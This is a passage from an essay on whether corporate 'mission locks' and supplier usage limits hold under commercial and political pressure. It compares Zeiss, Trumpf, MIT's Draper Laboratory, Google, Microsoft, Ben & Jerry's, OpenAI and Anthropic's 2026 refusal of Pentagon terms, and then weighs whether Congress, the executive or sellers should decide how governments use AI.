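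An order for submarine periscopes would serve all three of Zeiss's aims by keeping the factory busy, paying the workers and leaving a profit for science. Zeiss could therefore supply a military without violating its stated purpose, as could the aircraft-parts maker whose profits pay for cancer research.

Zeiss supplied military optics for more than a century. Its *History of Defense Systems* records rifle sights from 1892 and says the company made almost nothing but military optics during both world wars. *Zeiss Binocular Production Numbers, Military and Civilian*, a dehilster.info collection of figures from the company archive, shows production rising from 52,170 binoculars in 1913 to 198,554 in 1918, then falling to 37,978 in 1920. These totals include civilian sales, but those are unlikely to account for much of the wartime increase.

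The statute required the companies to tolerate employees of every origin, religion and political party. After the Nazis took power in 1933, their supporter Julius Dietz became the foundation's commissioner, the official who oversaw it. According to the Carl Zeiss Foundation, the authorities rewrote the statute without regard to the founder's wishes and removed that requirement. The companies' managers and Abbe's daughter, Grete Unrein, resisted, and the conflict led to a lawsuit against the state's interior minister. The old text was restored only in November 1945, after Germany's defeat.

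The same statute was very hard to change in peacetime. When the foundation began to discuss reforms in 2000, its governing bodies and the employees' representatives disagreed about how far the reforms could go. The dispute reached a regional appeals court, which confirmed that the foundation could adapt the statute within the conditions Abbe had set. The new version took effect in July 2004.

Abbe's statute restrained managers and employees acting under ordinary law, but not a government that had stopped respecting the law and already had a role in running the foundation. A supervisor with enough power to hold a foundation to its purpose may also have enough power to change that purpose. That risk is much smaller for OpenAI's Foundation, because the attorneys general who supervise it are state officials whom the Pentagon does not command, and American courts can review what they do.

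Zeiss stopped making military products in 2012, when it sold the division that made them to Cassidian, part of the aerospace group EADS. Zeiss's history gives no ethical reason for the sale. Cassidian continued the business, so armed forces could still buy the same equipment.

### A family changes its mind

Many German companies had avoided defence work because of German industry's cooperation with the Nazi regime. Trumpf, a family-owned German maker of machine tools and industrial lasers, gave up its reluctance without pressure from a Meeting or a commissioner. It is among the companies that have sought military contracts since Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, according to the news site Harici, which relayed a Financial Times report.

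Trumpf went further in October 2025, announcing that it would make its laser technology available for defence and develop drone-related military technology with the electronics company Rohde & Schwarz. *Trumpf confims its 2024-5 revenue dropped 16% to €4.3 billion* (2025) covers the announcement and the annual results released with it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes why other civilian manufacturers are also tempted by defence work. Germany's defence budget is due to reach €158.8 billion by 2029, arms makers can't keep up with demand, and many civilian manufacturers are short of orders.

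It is unclear how firmly the family's rule against weapons bound the company before this, or how much of the rule remains. A family charter is normally an agreement among the owners, so the people it restrains can usually amend it, and no outsider has the right to object. Such a charter can still stop one family member or a hired chief executive from taking an arms contract, but it offers little protection once the family as a whole changes its mind.

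Whether Trumpf lost a principle or revised one is a matter of opinion. The family could sincerely have decided, after the invasion, that supplying a democracy's armed forces was the more ethical choice. Falling revenue would have pushed it toward the same decision. People will always be suspicious when owners abandon a rule just as keeping it becomes expensive, but the timing doesn't prove that the owners were insincere.

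### A university gives up its laboratory

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to impose a limit on its Instrumentation Laboratory, whose staff had never wanted one. Under the engineer Charles Stark Draper, the laboratory designed gunsights in the Second World War. It later developed guidance systems for the Apollo moon missions and, according to its successor organisation, Draper, for the Navy's Polaris missile.

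Protests against the Vietnam War and nuclear research reached the laboratory in the late 1960s. In 1969 MIT's president, Howard Johnson, appointed a panel to review it and Lincoln Laboratory, MIT's other large military research centre. *Massachusetts Institute of Technology Standing Committee on Special Laboratories records, 1969-1972*, from the American Institute of Physics, describes committee records that cover the review and its aftermath.

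The panel soon found it hard to say which projects were military. Time's *Universities* reports that every member thought Poseidon, a submarine-launched nuclear missile, had become unsuitable for a university laboratory because it was past basic research. They disagreed about vertical-takeoff aircraft. Most members defended the project because the aircraft might speed up travel between cities and were nowhere near production. The linguist Noam Chomsky replied that governments would use them mainly to put down insurgencies. The two sides expected different customers for the same aircraft, and people writing usage policies for AI face a similar problem.

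In October 1969 MIT's governing Corporation decided that the laboratory should refuse weapons contracts and turn to civilian problems, especially those of cities. Draper, the laboratory's head, retired. He told The Harvard Crimson (*M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy*, 1969) that he didn't mind a laboratory for urban problems, "But why tear down what we've already built up?" He also predicted that a lack of money for civilian projects would drive some researchers to better-paid work elsewhere.

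MIT gave up the laboratory before it could find out whether he was right. Within about seven months, Johnson had announced that the university would hand it over to new owners, as The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs* reported. Draper says that the university set a deadline of 1 July 1973, and that the laboratory became an independent nonprofit that day.

The Navy was able to keep Draper Laboratory as a supplier. In *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* (1980), Wiltshire found that nuclear guidance systems dominated the laboratory's priorities and that its links with MIT had survived. In an anniversary history (2019), Draper counts the Navy's submarine missile programme among its great successes.

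MIT kept its principle in that it no longer ran a laboratory that designed missile guidance, but it lost any say in what the laboratory did next. As the owner, it could have tried to turn down Poseidon and keep the vertical take-off work. After 1973 a separate board made those decisions, and its members had no reason to share the Corporation's doubts. MIT's limit applied only to itself and, as with the Quakers and Galton, the weapons work continued outside the institution that objected. MIT did keep Lincoln Laboratory, which is now one of the federally funded research centres described earlier.

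### Google's contract and Google's pledge

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI under a programme called Project Maven. In April thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work. On 1 June, according to The Intercept (2018), executives told staff that Google would finish its 18-month contract in March 2019 and not renew it. They did not promise to stay out of other military AI contracts.

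Six days later Google published general principles. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that the company would refuse projects likely to cause overall harm, including many kinds of weapons and surveillance. "Vague" was a fair description, because Google had still not ruled out working for the military and would decide for itself what counted as a weapon.

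Google carried out its decision to leave Project Maven. The Pentagon had about nine months to prepare and continued with other contractors, including Palantir. Google's pledge not to pursue certain AI applications lasted six years and eight months, until the company's managers, who had written it, removed it on 4 February 2025. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, compared the new page with screenshots of the old one and found that a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" had gone. The privacy group EPIC objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that the replacement was vague enough to permit military weapons and surveillance.

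When Google dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, it argued that democracies should lead AI development, guided by values such as freedom and equality. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing suggests a connection but is weak evidence of one, because competitors were also moving into defence work by then. Google has since accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" standard.

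Google's employees had power in 2018 because the company needed them and many were angry about the same contract at once. That power did not give them a right to be consulted seven years later. A protest can persuade managers to adopt a rule, but unless it also changes who may repeal the rule, staff may have to protest again to keep it.

### Microsoft switches off a customer

Google declined to continue a contract, whereas Microsoft acted against a customer that was still using its service. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms of service did not allow mass surveillance of civilians, but the company had written those terms and could have changed them or ignored the report.

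Microsoft employees had been protesting about the company's Israeli contracts, and The New Arab reports that a dozen were fired or arrested. On 15 August Microsoft announced a review. On 25 September its vice chair and president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services, including cloud storage and AI, for a unit within Israel's defence ministry. He defended the company's right to do so in commercial terms: "Like every company, we decide what products and services to offer to our customers."

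The review helps show whether a supplier can detect misuse without spying on its customer. Smith said Microsoft never looked at the ministry's content. Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers* quotes him as saying that reviewers relied on the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Records like these can show that a military unit is renting an enormous amount of storage, and perhaps what its officers told the sales team. They are much less likely to expose a small project, or one the customer describes misleadingly. Microsoft also began this review only after journalists told it where to look.

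The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's article, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the newspaper's reporting. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's decision came seven weeks after the article, so the decision probably did little to interrupt the surveillance, though the unit did lose Microsoft's AI tools.

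Microsoft also limited its action to particular services, enforcing a rule about one use. In a letter published in October, Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International and other groups asked it to reconsider its wider dealings with the Israeli military and other government bodies, and to suspend all business that contributed to serious abuses by them.

### Leaving before and restricting after

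The later cases differ most usefully in how much time the customer had to adjust.

| Supplier | What it did | Warning to the customer | What the customer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, 1970 | Gave up the laboratory | About three years | Kept buying from the laboratory |
| Google, 2018 | Let a contract expire | About nine months | Continued with other contractors |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Disabled services in use | None reported, though the press had exposed the project seven weeks earlier | Had apparently already moved its data |
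| Anthropic, 2026 | Refused wider terms and offered to help with a change of supplier | Up to 180 days, set by the Pentagon | Turned to other AI companies |

A supplier that leaves at the end of a contract doesn't need to know what its customer is doing and doesn't cut anyone off in the middle of an operation, but it gives up all influence over the work. Microsoft kept some influence by staying, but it could act only because it had discovered the misuse and ran the servers. Galton could not have taken back a musket he had sold, and Anthropic cannot switch off the copy of Claude on a Pentagon network. Suppliers that sell on the General Services Administration's terms have given up the right to do what Microsoft did.

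A supplier can't assume that being easy to replace will protect it if it refuses a government's demands. In the older cases, governments roughly followed a pattern of tolerating refusal when they could easily buy elsewhere and using force when they couldn't. Britain had dozens of gunmakers and left the Quakers to deal with Galton, but it took control of Albright & Wilson when it needed phosphorus. Google's departure in 2018 also fits this pattern, since the Pentagon found other contractors. But the Pentagon tried to exclude Anthropic from far more than the disputed contract, even though other AI companies were willing to accept the Pentagon's terms.

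None of these suppliers faced an independent body that could make it keep its limit. Directors, owners and managers changed their own rules, and a government rewrote Zeiss's. The Quaker Meeting came closest, because it was independent of both the army and the gunmaker, Galton, and had formal authority over him. It spent more than a year trying to change his mind, and when that failed it could only expel him.

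## Do mission locks hold under commercial and political pressure?

A mission lock is any legal device meant to stop owners or managers from abandoning a company's stated purpose. The best-documented locks have mostly failed when the company depended on the people who opposed them. Unilever defeated the independent board of Ben & Jerry's over several years, and OpenAI's staff and investors defeated its nonprofit board in five days. OpenAI later planned to end the nonprofit's control, but the nonprofit kept it because two state attorneys general intervened. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is weaker evidence for mission locks than it looks, because its founders wanted to refuse anyway.

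### The ice cream board

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), gives the fullest account of the Ben & Jerry's dispute. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss, and the paper is much more critical of the board than of Unilever.

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and kept control through special voting stock after it sold shares to the public. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak. Unilever, a multinational consumer goods company, bought the business in 2000 and agreed as part of the deal to fill only two of the board's 11 seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them.

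The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and brand. It controlled charitable giving and could block a use of the trademark that it reasonably found inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom all employees ultimately reported.

This arrangement worked for about two decades, though the directors sometimes considered suing. The board says it stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. If so, the lock protected the town's jobs from a cost-cutting owner, much as its designers intended.

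The open conflict concerned Israel. The businessman Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream there under licence since the late 1980s, and his territory included land that Israel has occupied since 1967. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. Zinger kept selling in the settlements because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers based on where they live. On 19 July 2021 the company announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

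The announcement also included a promise that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added that line against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC that it disagreed.

At least six US states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of the stock. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value within days, although it had just published disappointing results. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure isolates the boycott's effect.

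The board had tried to end Zinger's licence. He sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the occupied territory under its Hebrew and Arabic names. He now owned the local business. The board, which was supposed to protect the brand, sued Unilever in July for giving part of it away.

Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever settled in December 2022. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It also promised to buy Palestinian almonds, and a later amendment set the amount at $2 million a year for at least ten years. The board won promises of perhaps $25 million for causes it favoured but could not reverse the licence decision.

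The money led to more litigation. Unilever rejected Mittal's first choice of charities, and an arbitrator found the rejection reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued Unilever again, accusing it of blocking donations and suppressing the board's statements about Israel. In June 2025, Unilever cut off the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, and said the foundation's trustees had resisted an audit.

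By the end of 2025 Unilever had separated its ice cream brands into the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum gave Ben & Jerry's new bylaws with a retroactive nine-year term limit, which removed Mittal and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees. Magnum has reportedly said it will appoint a new independent chair, who will choose new directors. In January 2026 the former directors asked the court for permission to challenge the changes. If they win, the lock will look much stronger than it does now.

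Fried and Reiter argue that the board had gone beyond its mission. Its listed priorities were things like sustainability and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and the company's articles call the mission "nonpartisan". But the articles they quote also commit the company to eliminating injustices in "international communities", so the board had an arguable case.

More fundamentally, the board could object to decisions but did not control the people who carried them out. It did not employ the staff, run the website or hold the money, and in the end it could not stop the owner from rewriting the rules that protected its seats.

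### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit board had far more power on paper. Under the 2019 structure, it fully controlled the for-profit business, and a notice advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The mission came before any obligation to make a profit.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to press reports that Fried and Reiter collect, some directors also thought he was commercialising products too quickly and telling them too little. The board had learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the business, got a few minutes' notice of the dismissal.

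Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. An OpenAI executive told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die, and one director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On 19 November the board said it stood by its decision and named a second interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that Altman would lead a new AI team there, along with colleagues.

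The next day 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. They included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped to remove Altman, and Mira Murati, the board's first choice as interim chief executive. On 22 November the board gave in. Altman returned, all but one of the directors agreed to leave, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

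OpenAI's board lost without any change to the legal rules. The directors had the power to dismiss Altman and could have refused to take him back. But most of what they controlled was the work of employees who could leave within a week and had a financial stake in the company. If the board had held out, it would have kept its authority over a company with almost no staff.

It is less clear that the mission itself was at stake. Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may have had reasons unrelated to safety, but they still regard the outcome as a defeat for safety because Altman stayed while Sutskever, Murati and other researchers with a reputation for caution eventually left, some to start competing companies.

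### What the nonprofit gave up and what it kept

OpenAI was founded in 2015 to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It dropped that phrase in 2019, when it created the capped-profit company. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap, and the word "safe" disappeared from the mission. Fried told Gioino that he considers the missing word unimportant because the attorneys general still require the foundation to focus on safety.

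Commercial pressure explains the end of the cap fairly well. Fried and Reiter report that the Japanese investor SoftBank made new funding conditional on replacing the capped company with one that had no limit on returns. OpenAI's December 2024 plan would also have left the nonprofit as a large shareholder without control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped that part of the plan.

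The cap and the nonprofit's control therefore came under pressure from the same need for money at the same time. The attorneys general let the cap go but insisted that the nonprofit keep control, and it did. This is the best evidence in these cases that an outside enforcer can make a lock hold. The lock now depends on officials who, Fried and Reiter warn, may lack the will or the staff to enforce it. It also depends on how the foundation's directors use their power, and Gioino writes that Altman himself selected the current board.

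Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, also tried to enforce its mission. In 2024 he sued, claiming that Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman had broken a founding agreement. He dropped that lawsuit in June and filed a similar one in August. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against him.

Musk lost on his own claims, but the verdict does not establish that OpenAI has kept its original promises, because a plaintiff can lose for other reasons, such as suing too late or having no enforceable agreement. The jury also did not have to decide whether the 2025 structure protects the public. The attorneys general's conditions stayed in force, and they would have mattered less if a founder had shown that he could enforce the mission himself.

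Musk's AI company, xAI, has reportedly given up its status as a benefit corporation. A company with a dominant owner can do this easily, because an owner who wants the change controls most of the stockholder vote. xAI's later acceptance of the Pentagon's "all lawful use" standard is therefore poor evidence of how benefit corporations behave.

### Do guardians do too little or too much?

These failures have two proposed explanations. The older is that companies gradually shed their social commitments because the market rewards those that do. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called this "amoral drift" in 2017.

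Their argument starts with takeovers. Suppose a company has a million shares worth $100 each, and a bidder who plans to cut costs by polluting a river offers $110. A shareholder with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. She might give up the $1,000 to save the river if the choice were hers alone. But she holds only 0.01% of the votes, so her refusal would almost certainly not save it, and she sells. Other shareholders reason the same way. Managers who foresee this have a motive to pollute the river themselves, because doing so raises the share price and keeps the bidder away.

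Companies usually try to protect their mission by taking power away from shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that this guards against the wrong people. AI companies depend unusually heavily on scarce researchers and on the large technology companies that supply computing power. Paying these "superstakeholders" with a share of future profits gives them both a reason to resist the mission and the means to do it. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft fit this description closely. Anthropic's employees may fit it too, since they hold stock and now vote on some of the matters that affect the trust.

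Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite failure, arguing that "guardians" may do too much because they answer to nobody. Guardians are their term for people who can override investors and choose their own successors. They use "Ben & Jerry's risk" to mean the danger that guardians will both hurt investors and damage the mission they are trying to serve, which they think happened at Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and at OpenAI in 2023. They expect few companies to install guardians in future unless investors can dismiss them.

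The two theories are more compatible than they first appear. At both companies the guardians made a drastic decision and people with more practical power reversed it, which gave later guardians good reason to be timid. Fried and Reiter themselves doubt that OpenAI's current directors will repeat the 2023 decision soon, partly because engineers could take an abandoned project to a competitor.

*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), an article in the Washington University Law Review, draws a different lesson from Ben & Jerry's. It blames a parent company that nobody could hold to account, and argues that parents should owe duties to their wholly owned benefit corporations. On this view, the guardians had too little power rather than too much. The record supports that reading at least as well, since Unilever could transfer the Israeli business to Zinger over the board's objection. Such a duty would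 have helped less at OpenAI, where the decisive threat came from employees who were free to resign.

Anthropic's legal advisers defended the stockholders' power to override its trustees as a safeguard for investors, and said that the majority required would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. Fried and Reiter think this "kill switch" made a breakdown much less likely but also made the trustees more cautious. Writing before Anthropic published its plans for the share sale, they expected a sale to dilute the founders and weaken their ability to block an override. After the sale, however, the founders held 50.1% of the general vote.

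Foundations and trusts have also controlled profitable companies, including Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey, for decades without a crisis. But these owners need the company's profits to pay for research or a school, so their mission locks have rarely had to hold against investors' interests.

Fried and Reiter say they have examined every company that combines investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit, and they found three. The structure failed at two of them. If these companies were a random sample, that result would be statistically compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 9% and 99%. How long each structure lasted also matters, because the one at Ben & Jerry's worked for longer than OpenAI has existed.

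Fried and Reiter cite a 2021 chapter by the law professors Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon, who doubt that public benefit corporation status alone moves directors away from maximising shareholder value. Counting the companies that keep the status would not show whether it constrains directors, because a company can keep the status and still change its behaviour.

A better study would compare PBCs with similar ordinary companies that received the same kind of profitable but objectionable offer. If PBCs refused 30% of such offers and ordinary companies refused 15%, researchers would need about 120 companies of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Finding that many would be very hard because most such offers stay private.

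### What Anthropic told investors about politics

Anthropic's registration statement of October 2026, filed for its share sale, is a rare example of a company describing the downsides of a political position. It devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). That section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

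In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned investors that its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. It also warned that it might be "disproportionately or selectively targeted". According to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), Axios reads this as a reference to the Trump administration, which the filing does not name, and says the company has no plans to change its behaviour.

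Other warnings concern customers. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) covered this risk in early October. Nolan adds that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases, or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

Warnings like these are easy to over-read, because a company lists risks partly so that investors can't later sue it for hiding them, which encourages long lists. The warnings also put no figure on the damage. They do show that Anthropic expected its position to keep harming it to some extent after the first court rulings. Anthropic had a reason to stress its losses in the lawsuit and a reason not to frighten investors in the prospectus. In both documents, the main danger is that other customers will be afraid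 to deal with a company the government dislikes.

The Pentagon's own business was small by comparison, with its 2025 agreement worth at most $100 million a year. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $100 million about every 13 hours. Revenue was much lower when Anthropic refused in February, and Hegseth was also threatening its business with other agencies and contractors, so the decision was braver than this comparison suggests. Still, investors who could read all these warnings bought $81.3 billion of stock in November.

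Anthropic's lock has therefore not faced the kind of pressure that made OpenAI's board give in, when holding out would have meant losing almost the entire staff. Anthropic's statements also suggest that it would not make every sacrifice for its mission. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the company will not act alone to slow the development of advanced AI, and wants the whole industry to slow down together. He thinks Anthropic understates in the filing how much it would give up for safety, which could mean that its real commitment is stronger than it told investors.

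### A working lock, or founders who agreed with it?

The court record shows only Dario Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, and his staff involved in the refusal, not the board or the trustees. It therefore doesn't support crediting the company's PBC charter or its trust for the refusal.

Suppose founders like these would refuse such terms nine times out of ten, whether their company had a strong trust, a weak one or none. A refusal would then provide no evidence about the trust.

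The trustees' silence is hard to interpret. They may have approved of everything Amodei did, advised him privately, or had little to do with it. In January 2026, a month before the refusal, the trust had three trustees and room for two more. Neil "Buddy" Shah was the only one of the original five still serving. Accounts also differ on which directors the trust chose. Fried and Reiter list Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a founder, among its four choices in April, but a description of the board in early October does not. If they are right, the company's president held one of the seats meant to check management.

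The trust's purpose would also have let the trustees support either accepting or refusing the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic describes the trust's role as helping to ensure that the company "responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation". Those goals include returns to stockholders, so trustees who thought the terms were good for the business and tolerable for the public could have supported them without departing from that purpose.

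Another decision from the same week suggests that the founders' judgement mattered more than the lock. On 24 February, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was relaxing a safety commitment. The company had previously paused work on a model that it might classify as dangerous, but would no longer do so if a competitor released a comparable or better one. Fried and Reiter cite this as an effect of competition. Within three days, under the same charter and trust, the company loosened one commitment and kept another even though keeping it did the company some harm. The lock did not prevent the first decision, and there is no evidence that it caused the second. Both are easy to explain if the company's leaders decided what the mission required each time.

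That explanation could still be wrong, because the trustees may have agreed with both decisions. Some future events would be much more informative:

- The founders want to sign a contract, and the directors chosen by the trust stop them.
- The trustees replace a director because of a government contract.
- Investors try to force out management for refusing a contract, and fail because they can't elect enough directors.
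- Anthropic keeps its limits after most of the founders have left, even though new managers want to drop them.

The first two would show that the trust can restrain the founders. The third would show only that the structure can protect the founders from investors, and that protection might come more from their own 50.1% vote than from the trust. If the trust blocked a contract and the founders and employees then changed its powers, that would be strong evidence that the lock does not hold.

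Anthropic could answer part of the question without waiting for a crisis by disclosing whether its directors voted on the Pentagon's terms, what the trustees knew beforehand and whether any of them disagreed. A record of the trustees pressing a reluctant chief executive to refuse would be much stronger evidence that the mission lock holds than the refusal itself.

### The same form with different answers

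Companies of different legal forms have both refused and accepted military work, or work close to it.

| Company and year | Legal form | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Ordinary corporation | Let its Project Maven contract expire |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Ordinary corporation | Disabled services for an Israeli military unit |
| Anthropic, 2026 | PBC with a controlling trust | Refused "all lawful uses" |
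| OpenAI, 2026 | PBC controlled by a foundation | Accepted "all lawful purposes", with some limits |
| Google, 2026 | Ordinary corporation | Accepted "all lawful uses" |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Ordinary corporation | Accepted similar language |

Google and Microsoft have each agreed to some government requests and refused others without changing their legal form. Anthropic and OpenAI, both PBCs with missions about benefiting humanity, gave opposite answers a day apart. The cases in the table are famous ones, not a random sample, and the requests differed. Microsoft, for example, acted against a foreign customer that had broken its terms. But in these cases, PBC status doesn't appear to predict what a company will do.

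Pressure from staff and the press explains the refusals at Google and Microsoft better than their leaders' beliefs do. Anthropic refused without any comparable public revolt by its staff, which suggests that its leaders' beliefs mattered more.

The cases also support Fried and Reiter's argument that guardians at one or two companies will do the public little good, because competitors without guardians will take the profitable work. A competitor with guardians may take it too. OpenAI, which has guardians, took the Pentagon's work the day after Anthropic refused it.

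A lock would be most useful years after a refusal, once the protests have ended and different people run the company. Google accepted "all lawful uses" almost eight years after leaving Project Maven. Anthropic's refusal is nine months old, and the people who made it are still in charge.

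## Who should decide how a government uses what it buys?

No single party has a good claim to decide every use. Congress has the best claim to set the outer limits, because a statute binds every office and every supplier, and the public can read it. Within those limits, the government should be able to choose its suppliers, and a supplier should be able to say in advance what it won't sell. Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over uses for which Congress had set few rules. A defence bill that might add more rules was still under negotiation in early December 2026.

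### The case for elected officials

In his order of 27 February, which TechNet quotes, President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon obey its "Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, thought it undemocratic for the company to limit military use of Claude. At the D.C. Circuit, 15 outside briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the Pentagon, though that count shows who felt threatened and doesn't settle who was right. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed the brief for the Pentagon.

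The argument for leaving these decisions to the government rests on accountability. Voters elect the president and Congress, who answer for a war at the next election, and military officers answer to those elected officials. A company's chief executive who bars the use of its product in a lawful strike answers to none of these people. A mission lock weakens accountability further because it also frees the executive from investors. Anthropic's trust may make the company more faithful to its purpose, but it gives voters no say in what that purpose requires.

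The argument also doesn't depend on the company being wrong. Someone who hates mass surveillance could still worry about the precedent, since the next supplier might forbid the government from using its software to defend an ally or enforce civil rights law.

Dependence adds a practical danger. If the Navy plans its supply routes with one company's model, and the company adds a ban on supporting blockades at renewal, the Navy must accept the ban or rebuild its planning system, perhaps during a war. The Pentagon's experience with Claude suggests that rebuilding is slow. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that about 90% of the classified AI work had moved to other suppliers by September, six months after the exclusion. The Pentagon could move that work only because other companies had accepted its terms.

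In June the administration made this position policy in a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. It allows narrow waivers for pressing needs, reportedly including one for the National Security Agency's use of Mythos. Vendors also may not disable, degrade or modify a model that troops depend on without the government's prior approval, according to Constantin.

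But "elected officials" covers two branches of government, and the January memorandum, the ultimatum and NSPM-11 all came from the executive branch without a vote in Congress. Where Congress has not legislated, an "any lawful use" clause lets the department that wants a particular use decide whether to allow it. NSPM-11 also revoked guardrails that the previous administration had set for military AI, so the executive branch was loosening its own rules while telling suppliers to rely on them.

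A defender of letting the executive decide could reply that voters elected a commander-in-chief, and that somebody has to decide when Congress hasn't legislated. That argument is good for operations abroad but weaker for surveillance at home, where the law exists largely to restrain the executive.

The executive, too, was still divided over Anthropic in September, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026). Even if the executive had complete authority over the use of force, that would justify only buying from another supplier, not the wider bans on Anthropic.

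### The case for the seller

A private company may normally decline a sale, and a government needs a statute such as the Defense Production Act to force one. Microsoft's Brad Smith relied on this freedom when he cut off services to an Israeli military unit. Anthropic claimed only the same freedom when it turned down the Pentagon's terms.

TechNet, speaking for companies that sell to the government, makes a more self-interested argument that may carry more weight with officials. It says its members will "rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth the risk if an agency can turn a contract dispute into a security finding. The Pentagon would then have fewer suppliers and become more dependent on them, which is what it fears. Support for Anthropic also extended beyond its own industry. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity, as did a group of retired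 senior officers and former service secretaries, so people with military experience don't all see a supplier's limits as a threat.

The developer usually knows most about how its product fails, because it sees mistakes across all its customers. This is a better reason to make it warn buyers than to let it veto uses. A drug maker prints the known dangers on the label, and American doctors may still prescribe the drug for purposes regulators never approved. A developer could likewise publish its product's error rates in picking targets and leave the decision to officers who know what the alternative is.

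Suppliers also say that the government must not punish them for speaking. The principle is sound, although the two courts disagreed about whether the government had violated it here. TechNet goes further and argues that the Pentagon was compelling Anthropic to alter an "expressive product", which is much harder to accept. If a model's refusals were protected speech even against a paying customer, an agency would violate the Constitution just by negotiating for software without them.

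The main problem with letting sellers restrict how a government uses their products is that the effect depends on how many of them do it. If one company out of five bans a use, the government buys from the other four and policy doesn't change. If all five ban it, they have in effect passed a law without a vote. Suppliers' freedom to set limits is therefore easiest to defend when it has the least effect on policy, and one company's contract can't protect the public from surveillance.

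### The case for legislation

*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, an October article by Allison McManus for the Center for American Progress, urges Congress to put limits in the annual defence bill. Dario Amodei's complaint about surveillance also supports legislation. If existing law was not written for AI, the obvious remedy is a new law that covers it.

A supplier's contract is a poor substitute for law. OpenAI has published only part of its agreement with the government, and it rewrote the surveillance terms within days. A resident whose phone appears in a military office's tracking database has no rights under the supplier's contract and will probably never learn that it exists.

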